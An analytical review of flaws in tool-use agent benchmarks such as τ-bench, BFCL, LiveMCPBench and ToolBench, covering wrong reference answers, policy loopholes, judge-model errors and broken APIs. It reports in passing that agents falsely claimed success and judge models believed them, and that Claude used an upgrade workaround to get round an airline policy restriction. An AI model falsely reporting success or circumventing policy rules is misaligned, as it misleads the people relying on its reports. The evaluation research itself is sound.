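On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same. After the corrections, Opus 4.5 led by 10.4 points. Opus 4.1 also overtook Sonnet 4.5, but its lead of 0.5 points is too small to show which is better. According to the announcement, most of its evaluations are averages of five runs. If these scores are too, variation between runs gives the changes in the gaps between models a standard error of up to 5 or 6 points. Opus 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4.5 grew by about twice that.

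Loopholes cannot explain all of Opus 4.5's gain. The seven tasks in Cao's audit make up 14 percent of the airline set, so correcting them could raise a model's score by at most 14 points. Anthropic's corrections also covered other faults in the tasks and the grading.

Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or measure how reliably they follow policies. OpenRouter, which routes requests to different model providers, still runs the τ²-bench version of Yao and colleagues' airline tasks continuously, but uses the results to compare providers rather than the capabilities of models.

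### How the seven tasks affected scores

| Task | Point in dispute | Reference | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Compensation without a change or cancellation | 50-dollar certificate | 0/4 | 0/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Compensation for a business-class customer who has not asked for a change | No certificate | 4/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 13 | Cancelling and rebooking to change a destination | Transfer to a human | 2/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
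| 27 | Compensation without a change or cancellation | 150-dollar certificate | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| 29 | Cancelling and rebooking to change a destination | Direct change to the booking | 0/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| 32 | Upgrading, then changing the flight | Upgrade, then change | 1/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| 45 | Upgrading, then changing the flight | Refusal | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Seven affected tasks | | | 32.1% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
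| Other 43 tasks | | | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% |
| All 50 tasks | | | 60.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 scored 32.4 points lower on the seven affected tasks than on the other 43, while Kimi and Mistral each scored about 5 points lower. GPT-5 ranked last of the three models on the affected tasks and first on the others. Removing the affected tasks widens GPT-5's overall lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points but doesn't change the order of the three models.

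Changing the references for the seven affected tasks could not have put Kimi ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5 passed 28 more runs than Kimi on the other 43 tasks, and each model made only 28 runs on the affected seven. Even if Kimi had passed all 28 of those runs and GPT-5 none, the two would only have tied.

The models were also less consistent on the affected tasks. Cao found that the variance across each model's four runs of a task averaged 0.110 on affected tasks and 0.068 on the others. The only models to pass all four runs of an affected task were GPT-5, on task 5, and Kimi, on task 13. Pass^4 on the affected tasks is therefore one in seven for GPT-5 and Kimi and zero for Mistral.

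Cao argues that the affected tasks cannot simply be harder than the rest, because the strongest model lost the most. This pattern fits faulty scoring, since a model that would otherwise pass a task loses more when the evaluator rejects good answers. But with only seven tasks, the standard error of GPT-5's 32.4-point gap is up to 16 points, and the gaps for Kimi and Mistral could easily be due to chance. The second stage of the audit also started from tasks with at least one failed run. A task with a loophole that every run passed would have stayed in the comparison group, which makes the affected tasks look worse.

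Some of the failures were unrelated to loopholes. According to Cao's case notes, seven of Kimi's 16 failed runs on these tasks ended in tool errors or missing data. At least seven of Mistral's 18 failures were ordinary mistakes, such as accepting a customer's false claim to be a Gold member or issuing a certificate for the wrong amount. The policy's wording better explains GPT-5's failures. In task 2, for example, GPT-5 withheld the certificate in all four runs because the customer was not changing or cancelling the booking.

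### The dispute over compensation

Under the airline's policy, if a customer complains about a delayed flight "and wants to change or cancel the reservation", the agent can offer a certificate for $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The customer must also be a Silver or Gold member, have travel insurance or be flying business class.

In tasks 2 and 27, the customers keep their bookings and the references issue certificates. Cuadron and colleagues call both references wrong because the agent has not first changed or cancelled anything. Cao considers the clause ambiguous, since it can be read strictly, as requiring a change or cancellation first, or more leniently, as only describing when agents usually issue certificates. *PolicyBank* (2026), a paper on how agents interpret policies, attributes the problem to the policy and treats compensation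 as the intended result, because the delay is equally inconvenient for a customer who keeps the booking.

| Source | Meaning of the clause | What needs correcting | Right action in tasks 2 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and colleagues | A change or cancellation must come first | The references | No certificate |
| Cao | Unclear | The policy, or the evaluator's single answer | Either |
| *PolicyBank* | A change or cancellation must come first | The policy | Certificate |

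The wording supports Cuadron and colleagues, because the clause twice mentions changing or cancelling, and neither mention has any effect under the lenient reading. Cao reports that agents consistently read a change or cancellation as a precondition, although Mistral issued certificates without one in a few runs. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 clean airline tasks also lists certificates issued without their preconditions as a reason for excluding tasks.

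Cao counters that a trained annotator would not have misread a clear clause. But τ-bench's annotators also entered the wrong passengers and charged for free bags, so a simple mistake is plausible. Task 5 makes it more plausible, because its reference fits the strict reading while the references for tasks 2 and 27 require the lenient one. The customer in task 5 flies business class and has not asked to change or cancel, and the reference forbids compensation.

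Cao, like Cuadron and colleagues, would accept an agent that withheld the certificate, so on either view GPT-5's four failures in task 2 were false failures. Cao would also accept Mistral's one pass in that task, but Cuadron and colleagues would call it a false pass.

The evaluator can fail an agent that issues the right certificate, as it did in one run of task 27. GPT-5 decided that it had to change the customer's flights before issuing a certificate, so it changed them and then issued the $150 certificate specified in the reference. The evaluator recorded that both reference actions matched but still failed the run, because the reference database did not include the flight change.

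The reference trajectory for task 29 may also conflict with the policy. The customer wants to replace a round trip between Detroit and New York's LaGuardia airport with one between Detroit and JFK. The policy allows changes to a booking only if the origin and destination stay the same, yet the reference changes the booking directly. This breaks the rule unless the two New York airports count as one destination. Cuadron and colleagues replaced the direct change with a cancellation and a new booking.

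On that view, Kimi's two passes and Mistral's three on task 29 were false. GPT-5 refused to change the booking in three of its four runs and passed none. Reviews of only failed runs cannot find false passes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two manual reviews of the airline tasks with reviews by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models received only failed runs, along with the policy and the reference.

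If tasks 2, 27 and 29 are counted as annotation conflicts, four tasks with loopholes remain. GPT-5 passed nine of its 16 runs on those four, or 56 percent, only 8 percentage points below its result on the 43 unaffected tasks. Most of the loss that Cao attributes to ambiguous policy may therefore come from wrong references.

### Why the retail tasks were unaffected

The retail policy also has gaps. Agents may call the tool for modifying an order only once, but the policy does not specify whether a failed call counts, or what customers can do with an order after an agent has modified it.

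Cao found that the retail tools prevent agents from acting on either ambiguity. When an agent modifies a pending order, the tool changes the order's status, and the other tools then reject further changes. An airline booking keeps its status after a change, so an agent can upgrade it and then change the flights. According to the airline policy, the tools also do not check whether a customer qualifies for cancellation or compensation.

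| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional clauses in the policy | 24 | 13 |
| Checks built into the tools | 18 | 32 |
| Statuses that block further action | 1 | 4 |
| Loopholes in the policy | 15 | 2 |
| Tasks affected | 7 | 0 |

Cao suggests that a loophole affects scores when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. The design of the retail tools supports this explanation for the two retail loopholes. But the airline domain has both a more complex policy and more permissive tools, so comparing the two domains cannot separate the effects of policy and tools. Making the airline tools stricter or the retail tools looser, without changing the policies, would test the explanation better.

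Two retail loopholes are also too few to show a pattern. Five of the 15 airline loopholes affected at least one task. If each retail loophole had the same one-in-three chance of doing so, there would be about a 44 percent chance that neither did.

### What τ³-bench changed

Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, says τ³-bench was released on 18 March 2026. According to the README in the repository for Yao and colleagues' benchmark, the maintainers made more than 75 task fixes across the airline, retail and banking domains. They removed wrong reference actions, clarified instructions, corrected impossible constraints and specified what customers should do if they cannot get their first choice.

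Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, credits the corrections to outside audits, especially Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified, and to contributions from users. Several of the contributions came from Anthropic, whose own models are tested on the benchmark. The corrected version of task 45 does not give credit for Claude's workaround, however, because the expected response is still a refusal.

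Cao compared the task files and found changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven in the audit. If the maintainers had picked the 29 tasks at random, the chance of including all seven would be 1.6 percent. The overlap only weakly confirms that the seven tasks contain loopholes, because the maintainers and Cao both looked for tasks that agents had failed.

| Task | Revision in τ³-bench |
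|---|---|
| 2 | The customer refuses to change or cancel, and the reference no longer issues a certificate |
| 5 | The customer does not want to change or cancel |
| 13 | The customer refuses a new booking |
| 27 | The reference no longer issues a certificate |
| 29 | The reference cancels the booking and makes a new one |
| 32 | The customer asks for an upgrade followed by a separate flight change |
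| 45 | The customer refuses any upgrade |

The text of the airline and retail policies did not change. Cao objects that the ambiguities therefore remain for anyone who writes a new task. Cao also argues that tasks 32 and 45 now contradict each other, since task 32 permits the upgrade workaround and task 45 does not.

The second objection is overstated. In task 45 the customer now refuses to upgrade, so the agent cannot use the workaround even if the policy permits it. An agent that considers the workaround allowed with the customer's consent can therefore pass both task 32 and task 45. Task 32 remains a problem because an agent that believes the restriction survives an upgrade will fail it, even though the policy doesn't show that belief is wrong.

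Cao would add a sentence telling agents not to propose an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer asks for it. This rule gives the intended result in both tasks and would also guide future ones. Anthropic's experiment suggests that models would follow such a rule. The exact wording matters, though, because Anthropic's text ruled out every route to a modification, which would have made the reference for task 32 an annotation conflict. After any change to the policy, someone would have to recheck all the references that depend on it.

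Sierra's announcement does not give scores for the same models before and after the fixes. Anthropic's scores for three Claude models are the closest substitute, although its corrected tasks may differ from those in τ³-bench. Scoring faults can also favour weak models. *J-tau* found that small models such as Qwen3.5-4B scored much lower once empty and malformed outputs counted as failures.

The banking domain introduced in τ³-bench has similar defects. Agents there have to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, compared 2,572 failed banking runs with their references and found tasks that no correct agent could pass. In these tasks, the reference either contradicted the policy and the customer's instructions or depended on something they left open. The researchers had to correct both tasks and tools before using the domain.

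When τ³-bench was released, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25 percent of the banking tasks. The success rate reached only 40 percent when Sierra supplied the exact documents needed. Sierra concluded that models struggle to understand the rules and reason correctly from them. Some of the remaining failures may instead have come from tasks whose rules do not determine the answer.

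## Human review of verdicts in BFCL, τ²-bench, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench

Vaghasiya and colleagues counted wrong verdicts, whereas most audits of tool-use benchmarks count defective tasks. Their reviewers read the complete records of 496 runs on four benchmarks, decided whether each agent had done what the user asked, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5 percent). The researchers ran only one model on each benchmark, so the audit can't show whether the wrong verdicts caused any models to be misranked. Results for several models on LiveMCPBench, and on a rival benchmark from the same researchers, give some evidence on this.

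### The review

The audit appeared on 30 June 2026. Kimi-K2.6 attempted the τ²-bench tasks and MiniMax-M2.7 attempted the rest. Three reviewers examined the user's request, the tool calls and their results, the changes to the data and the final reply, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Benchmark | How it scores | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | State comparison and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% | 6–17% |
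| MCP-Atlas | A model checks the answer against a list of claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% | 8–22% |
| BFCL version 4 | Matching of calls, and state comparison | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | 15–26% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the whole run | 95 | 29 | 30.5% | 22–40% |

These rates depend on both the benchmark and the model, so another model could have produced a different order of benchmarks. The two benchmarks with judging models have the highest and second-lowest rates, so the table also doesn't support the idea that judging models are generally worse than fixed checks.

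The review took 89 hours of annotator time, an average of 10.8 minutes per run. If all three annotators read every run, each spent under four minutes on it on average, a short time for a record with dozens of tool calls. The paper's account of the review does not report how often the annotators agreed or mention hiding the official verdict from them.

Vaghasiya and colleagues break the errors down by direction only for τ²-bench, where they found eight false failures and three false passes. Kimi's score was therefore five runs, or 4.5 points, too low. That is close to the sampling error of such a score. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run benchmarks, lists a standard error of 3.6 points for GPT-5's retail score of 82.5 percent. On BFCL, the 40 wrong verdicts could have lowered MiniMax's score by as much as 20 points, or they could have largely cancelled out.

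### One label for different failures in BFCL

Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 runs from BFCL's base multi-turn category. The evaluator had passed 25 and failed 25. It labelled 20 of the failures as state mismatches and the other five as turns in which the model made no call.

The mismatch label covers some real failures, such as leaving out an action the user asked for. It also covers differences in punctuation and in fields irrelevant to the request, because the evaluator compares whole objects. For example, if the model sends the correct message but ends it with a full stop that the reference message lacks, the run gets the same label as one in which the model sent nothing. The audit does not report how many of the 20 failures were false.

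Some of these disagreements may reflect different standards more than defects. Vaghasiya and colleagues object that the evaluator can end a run before the model corrects an earlier mistake. But BFCL requires every turn to succeed, and a user who asked for something in the second turn might reasonably count it as a failure if the model delivered it in the fourth. A reviewer who judges the conversation by its final result will be more lenient than BFCL was meant to be.

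The audit found that a fifth of the verdicts on its 200 runs were wrong, and Chen and colleagues found defects in 71.5 percent of the base multi-turn tasks in BFCL version 3. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a sound estimate of how often a defect changes a verdict, because the samples are different. The audit's runs were scored partly by matching calls, a method BFCL uses for its single-turn tasks.

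### A correct total that failed

In the audit's main example of a false failure, a customer asks the agent to cancel two flight bookings, XEHM4B and 59XX6W, and to give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two bookings remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. The final database and all five expected actions match the reference. The run fails because the reply does not contain "1628", a total that still includes the bookings the customer wanted to cancel.

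The paper lists this case under τ²-bench Retail, but it belongs to the airline domain. Cuadron and colleagues list booking XEHM4B among their airline corrections, and the retail domain has no flights. The audit's count of 112 is close to the retail set's 114 tasks and far above the airline set's 50. So either the sample mixes the two domains or the example comes from a different set of runs. This matters for the 9.8 percent rate because wrong references are much more common in airline tasks than in retail ones.

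Cuadron and colleagues had found another fault in what appears to be the same task. The agent has to upgrade the customer's ticket before cancelling it, and the original reference upgrades it to economy. They argue that the policy requires business class. If they are right, an agent that followed the policy would fail the state comparison whatever total it gave, and the agent in the audit matched the reference by making the wrong upgrade. Neither audit mentions the fault that the other found.

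The error is in the reference, so how the evaluator searches for the text makes little difference. A judging model that compared the reply with a required total of $1,628 would also fail the agent.

### A return that never happened

In the audit's example of a false pass, from the retail domain, a customer wants to return two orders, but the agent transfers the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The run passes because the reference also leaves the database unchanged and no other condition requires a return. Similarly, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks.

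Whether this pass was wrong depends on why the agent transferred the customer, which Vaghasiya and colleagues do not explain. In a similar retail task, also with two orders, the agent in the original reference returned several items and then transferred the customer, who could not get the refund through PayPal. Cuadron and colleagues deleted the return, arguing that an agent should take no irreversible action once a customer has asked for a human. If the same thing happened in the audit's example, the agent acted correctly and the reviewers' verdict was wrong.

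τ²-bench does have a place for conditions that would catch a missing action. A sample airline task on EvalScope has separate lists for expected actions, for information the agent must communicate and for plain-language statements about how the agent should behave. In that task the expected actions only look up data and the list of required information is empty, so only the plain-language statements could fail a silent agent.

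### Judging models

MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench run on real MCP servers, where a task such as summarising today's news has no fixed answer. Both use a model as a judge, but the judge's role differs between them.

In MCP-Atlas, the judging model compares the agent's answer with a list of factual claims and can give partial credit. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, criticises LiveMCPBench for asking for one overall verdict, because a judge may then treat a long answer differently from a short one that is equally correct. A list of claims reduces this problem, but a judge that sees only the answer can't tell whether the agent found a fact with the tools, remembered it from training or guessed it. Vaghasiya and colleagues list such answer-only scoring among the causes of error.

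*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools. Its judge, DeepSeek-V3, receives the task, the full record of the run, the tool descriptions and a list of key points that a successful run must satisfy, then returns success or failure. People checked the key points in advance.

Mo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3's verdicts with human ones on runs by two Claude models. They give the agreement rate as 78.95 percent in one place and 81.05 percent in others. The figures are consistent if the first covers both models (150 of 190 runs) and the second covers only Claude Sonnet 4 (77 of 95). That leaves 40 disagreements, which they sorted by cause:

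| Cause | Share | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent falsely reported success and the judge believed it | 45% | 18 |
| The judge and the human disagreed on whether the result was complete | 30% | 12 |
| One of them was stricter about details such as formatting | 17.5% | 7 |
| Other causes, mostly human mistakes | 7.5% | 3 |

A majority vote of ten judge models agreed with humans on 77.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, slightly less often than DeepSeek-V3 alone. Voting removes errors that judges make independently but not errors that most of them share, and several models may well accept the same confident false report of success.

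Model judges can be much more accurate when the question is narrower. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a paper on training models that search with images, a model judge and a human disagreed on three of 100 cases. The human did not know which model had produced an answer or what the judge had decided. All three disagreements involved one of two kinds of borderline decision, such as whether to accept "modern" when the reference answer is "contemporary". Comparing a short answer with a known one is far easier than reading a long run and working out whether a file was saved.

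### How the judge's errors affected two models

Mo and colleagues also published F1 scores for the judge, which make it possible to work out how many errors went each way. F1 is calculated as

F1 = 2 × (runs passed by both) / (2 × (runs passed by both) + disagreements).

For Claude Sonnet 4, F1 is 0.8732 with 18 disagreements, so the judge and the humans both passed 62 runs. The judge passed 75 runs in total, so 13 were false passes, and the other five disagreements were runs that the judge failed and the humans passed. The same calculation works for Claude Opus 4.

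| Model | Passed by the judge | Passed by humans | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 (78.9%) | 67 (70.5%) | 13 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67 (70.5%) | 63 (66.3%) | 13 | 9 |

The judge's verdicts put Sonnet's score 8.4 points higher than the human verdicts did, and Opus's 4.2 points higher. Sonnet leads by eight runs under the judge's verdicts and by four under the humans'. With 95 tasks, neither lead is large enough to show which model is better.

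To test whether the choice of judge affects the ranking, Mo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B rescore the stored runs of all 12 models. Every score fell by 1 to 13 points. Three of the 66 pairs of models changed order, and Kendall's correlation between the two rankings, adjusted for ties, was 0.88. All three reversals were among models that DeepSeek-V3 had scored within about 5 points of each other. Qwen2.5-72B ranked two places higher under its own scoring than under DeepSeek-V3's, although it led the next model by only one task.

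This is reassuring about large differences between models, but it tests only whether two judges agree. If both accept the same false reports of success, their rankings can agree and still differ from a ranking based on human verdicts.

### Twenty-three runs of the same setup

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent (55 to 73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

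Vaghasiya and colleagues used the default scorer in OpenBench, a program for running benchmarks. The scorer differs from Mo and colleagues' design in two ways. It has a model write new key points for every task in every run, using the human-written steps only if this fails, and its default judge is GPT-4.1 Mini. In Mo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 Mini agreed with humans about 75 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The 30.5 percent error rate and the spread between runs may therefore reflect OpenBench's version more than LiveMCPBench as designed.

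Mo and colleagues found that most judges agreed with humans more often when they used model-written key points. But rewriting the key points each time can make verdicts inconsistent. For a news summary, one version might require the agent to save a PDF and the next might require only a summary, so the same run could fail under the first and pass under the second.

The 5.4 points combine at least three kinds of variation:

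- the agent behaves differently from run to run
- the key points change
- the judge can reach a different verdict on the same record and the same key points

Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't separate them. That would require rescoring a fixed set of runs many times, first with fixed key points and then with new ones. The agent alone could account for a large part of the spread. If its results varied as much per task as those of the coding agents that Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus reran, the gap between the highest and lowest scores in 23 runs on 95 tasks would be roughly 6 to 17 points, compared with the 18.9 observed here.

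A fourth source may be something that affected many tasks in a run at once, such as a server that was down. If each task passed or failed independently, the standard deviation could not exceed √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. The true limit is lower, because that figure assumes every task had the same chance of passing, and some tasks are surely easier than others. The observed standard deviation was 5.4 points, but with only 23 runs, it is uncertain by about 0.8 points.

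The full range exaggerates the problem for someone comparing two models, because a range keeps growing as runs are added. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 5.4, or 7.6 points. In Mo and colleagues' results, eight of the 12 models scored between 38.9 and 48.4 percent. If their scores vary as much as those in the audit, single runs can't establish the order of these eight. Claude Sonnet 4's 26-point lead over GPT-5 is too large for such variation to explain. Averaging five runs per model would reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 7.6 points to 3.4.

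### Tool-Veritas

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as a better design. Its code checks directly observable results, such as whether a record changed, and a judging model assesses only qualities that code can't check. Microsoft's ThinkingBox framework divides the work similarly. Code checks actions and records, and a model answers narrow questions, such as whether the reply told a hotel guest that a room preference was not guaranteed.

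Six models attempted 70 Tool-Veritas tasks, and the verdicts matched those of expert reviewers in 401 of 420 runs (95.5 percent). All 19 errors were correct runs marked as failures.

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas | Passed by reviewers | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 | 6 |
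| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 | 4 |

Tool-Veritas's 95.5 percent agreement with reviewers is not comparable with the rates for the other four benchmarks, as Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge, because the tasks and most of the models are different. High agreement is also easier to reach on easy tasks. Reviewers passed 365 of the 420 runs, so an evaluator that passed every run would have agreed with them 87 percent of the time, about as often as MCP-Atlas did in the audit. Tool-Veritas does better than that, especially on runs by Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model. But of the 74 runs it marked as failures, reviewers considered 19 (about a quarter) successful.

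A few wrong verdicts can also affect a comparison between models. The top five models have 64 to 66 passes each according to the reviewers, and 58 to 66 according to Tool-Veritas. No two models swap places, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-4o-mini by eight tasks (11 percentage points) on the benchmark and by two (3 points) in the reviewers' judgment, because all six false failures in this pair went to GPT-4o-mini.

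A fairer test would apply both kinds of evaluator to the same runs, with reviewers who did not know either verdict. It would also help if outsiders ran it, since the researchers are comparing their own benchmark with its competitors. Bhat, who co-wrote the audit, has a further interest in the audited benchmarks. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (Ghugarkar, Bhat and McAuley, 2025) used BFCL version 3 and τ²-bench to test an agent from CoreThink AI, where Bhat and Ghugarkar worked.

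### Responses and fixes

The maintainers of the four benchmarks do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Some of the τ²-bench errors may already have been fixed when the audit appeared, because τ³-bench, with its corrected tasks, had come out three months earlier. The τ³-bench announcement from Sierra, Yao and colleagues' company, doesn't list individual tasks, so it is unclear whether the required total of "1628" was corrected.

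Anyone running LiveMCPBench through OpenBench could remove one source of variation without waiting for a new release, by generating the key points once, checking them and using the same list for every model. The other errors are harder for maintainers to act on. Vaghasiya and colleagues promise to release the records of the reviewed runs and their corrected evaluators, but in August 2026 the paper's Hugging Face page did not link to a dataset. Apart from the few cases described in the paper, maintainers could not find the 92 disputed verdicts or challenge the reviewers' reading of them.

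## ToolBench and live services: tools that change after the answers are recorded

A benchmark can be correct on release and become defective later if its tasks call online services that its authors do not control. A weather service may close, start charging, rename a field or return different data as the weather changes. A recorded answer then stops matching the tool's output, or the task becomes impossible.

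Tool changes lower scores most for models tested late. Suppose a model passes 60 percent of a benchmark's tasks at the benchmark's release. A better model comes out a year later, when a fifth of the tasks no longer work. It would have passed 70 percent of the original benchmark, but it scores 56 percent (0.8 × 70) and ranks below the older model.

### ToolBench in 2023 and 2024

ToolBench is the best-documented case. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 53,190 APIs (functions that programs can call over the internet) from the RapidAPI marketplace. They kept 16,464 after filtering out unreliable ones, such as those that returned errors. ChatGPT then wrote tasks that needed these APIs.

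The ToolBench researchers recorded no reference trajectories for the test tasks, because the services change and a task can have countless solutions. They had ChatGPT judge each run, and warned that a fair comparison requires every model to use the same version of the APIs.

By early 2024, many of ToolBench's APIs had stopped working. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested them with calls written by GPT-4 Turbo, and only 44.4 percent succeeded. Most of the other calls failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the researchers' key did not give access. Some failures also came from errors in ToolBench's processing of the documentation, so the failure rate somewhat overstates how many APIs had stopped working.

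Guo and colleagues also reran two ways of using ChatGPT on 200 of the tasks. One follows a single path to an answer, and the other backs up and tries another path when one fails.

| Method | Original pass rate (%) | Three reruns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | 41.5 | 33.0, 31.5, 37.5 |
| Search | 54.5 | 50.5, 46.5, 55.0 |

Both averages fell, by 7.5 and 3.8 points, and the search method stayed ahead. The 3.8-point drop is small compared with the 8.5-point spread between reruns. Both methods also scored lower with ToolLLaMA, a model that Qin and colleagues had trained on ToolBench data.

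ToolBench's pass rule was a problem in addition to the broken APIs. A run passed automatically if the evaluator labeled its task unsolvable, and the evaluator decided this separately for each run. On the same 200 tasks, it labeled 23 to 40 unsolvable in the single-path runs and 54 to 68 in the search runs. The number of answers it marked correct was about the same for both methods, at 16 to 20 in the single-path runs and 17 to 22 in the search runs.

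The extra "unsolvable" tasks account for about 15 of the 17 points in the search method's average lead. This figure is approximate because the published counts are slightly too low to produce some of the single-path pass rates. Under this rule, a broken API could have helped a model if the API's failure led the evaluator to label the task unsolvable.

### How StableToolBench replaced the missing services

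Guo and colleagues put a server between the model and the APIs. It handles each call in up to three steps:

1. It looks for a stored response to the same call with the same arguments.
2. If it has none, it calls the real API.
3. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the API's documentation and up to five stored examples.

The server saves each new response, real or invented, so a later model that makes the same call gets the same result.

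The researchers also fixed the set of solvable tasks in advance by having three language models vote on each task, which cut the test set from 1,100 tasks to 765. They then replaced the old evaluator with GPT-4 Turbo. Neither step was very accurate. The three voters matched human judgments of solvability 71 to 82 percent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo matched human judgments of answers 74 percent of the time, against 68 percent for the old evaluator, a difference of three answers in a sample of 50.

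The server made scores more stable. Disabling some of the working tools lowered scores considerably without the server, but disabling half of them made little difference once it was used. However, the cache held about 97 percent of the responses needed by methods whose earlier runs had helped fill it, compared with 76 to 91 percent of those needed by newer models, so the newer models depended more on live or invented responses.

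### Whether the methods changed order

ToolBench and StableToolBench both report average pass rates for the same six combinations of model and method.

| Model and method | ToolBench (%) | StableToolBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, search | 71.1 | 58.5 |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 66.7 | 46.6 |
| ChatGPT, search | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, single path | 57.2 | 48.2 |
| ChatGPT, single path | 40.2 | 46.6 |
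| ToolLLaMA, single path | 29.0 | 33.9 |

Three of the 15 pairs changed order and one became a tie, which gives a Kendall correlation of about 0.55. ToolLLaMA with search dropped from second to joint fourth, and ChatGPT with search rose from third to first.

Broken APIs cannot be the only cause of this, because the tasks, the evaluator and the pass rule also changed. For all three models, the search method did worse relative to the single-path method than before. That is the expected effect of removing automatic passes, most of which had gone to search runs.

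### How faithful the simulated responses are

Guo and colleagues showed three people real and simulated responses to 70 calls, and the participants often could not tell which was which. In a separate check, a reviewer found that 45 of 50 simulated responses reasonably followed the documentation. But a response can follow the documentation and still be false. For a question about today's weather, for example, the researchers asked only for a plausible temperature.

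*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later compared agents' scores with real and simulated tools. Many of the APIs needed for the original test tasks were gone, so the researchers wrote new tasks for working APIs and kept 158. Agents scored much lower when GPT-4o simulated the tools than when they used the real ones. Their scores were close to those with real tools when the simulator was MirrorAPI, a small model trained on about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses.

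MirrorAPI is much less faithful for APIs it has not seen in training. The researchers scored how closely its responses matched real ones in meaning, with 100 for identical responses. MirrorAPI scored 89 to 94 on familiar APIs, while GPT-4o scored 53 to 56. On successful calls to unfamiliar APIs, MirrorAPI scored 70 and GPT-4o scored 63. A simulator like this is therefore better at preserving services that researchers have already recorded than at simulating new ones.

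Changing the simulator can also change how methods compare. In the 2024 version of StableToolBench, search beat the single path by 12.7 points with ToolLLaMA. The lead was only 0.1 points with a version of MirrorAPI trained further on the benchmark's own calls. The researchers suggest that search helps less when fewer APIs fail, since there is less need to retry. This is plausible but doesn't fully explain the smaller lead, because the 2024 server also replaced most failed calls and search still led there. The evaluating model had also changed.

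GPT-4 Turbo's version and settings mattered less. Across four configurations of the 2024 simulator, individual scores varied by up to 4.1 points, but the order of eight methods was the same under three configurations, and only two adjacent methods swapped places under the fourth.

### Local databases instead of online services

Another way to keep answers valid is to host everything locally. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turns questions from BIRD, the database-query benchmark, into tasks with more than 2,500 tools. "Live" here means that a model can call the tools and get real results. The tools run on 11 fixed databases, so the answers cannot go out of date.

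The researchers compared the result of each task's reference calls with the result of BIRD's original query, and discarded the task if they differed. This catches errors in the conversion but not errors in BIRD itself, because a faithful conversion of a wrong query gives the same wrong answer. Jin and Zhu found faults in nearly half of the BIRD questions they examined, so Live API-Bench has probably inherited many errors, though nobody seems to have counted them.

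### Broken and changing MCP servers

Benchmarks built on real MCP servers share ToolBench's problem. For LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues started with 5,588 server configurations from a marketplace. They removed servers that needed access keys and checked that the remaining tools worked, which left 70 servers with 527 tools. The benchmark has no fixed answers that could become outdated, but a server can still fail after the selection. Such failures may partly explain why scores varied so much in Vaghasiya and colleagues' reruns.

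No study appears to have measured how many LiveMCPBench tasks have stopped working. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, gives a rate for MCP servers in general. Afsar randomly selected 400 servers that run locally as npm (JavaScript) packages from the official registry and tried to start each one once.

| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 195 | 48.8% |
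| Failed to start | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

Some of the failures may have been temporary. The failures may also be due as much to the tester's setup as to the server. According to *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), 28.6 percent of MCP faults concern the configuration between a server and its host, the program that connects to it.

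In a hand-picked set of 24 servers, 16 (66.7 percent) started. Afsar attributes the difference of 17.9 percentage points to selection, but the hand-picked set is so small that the 95 percent interval for the difference just includes zero.

Servers on the open internet may disappear even faster. Afsar cites a security audit, *Exposed by Design* (2026), in which 41.6 percent of confirmed servers vanished within three days. Some of these may have been temporary test installations, which a benchmark would be unlikely to use.

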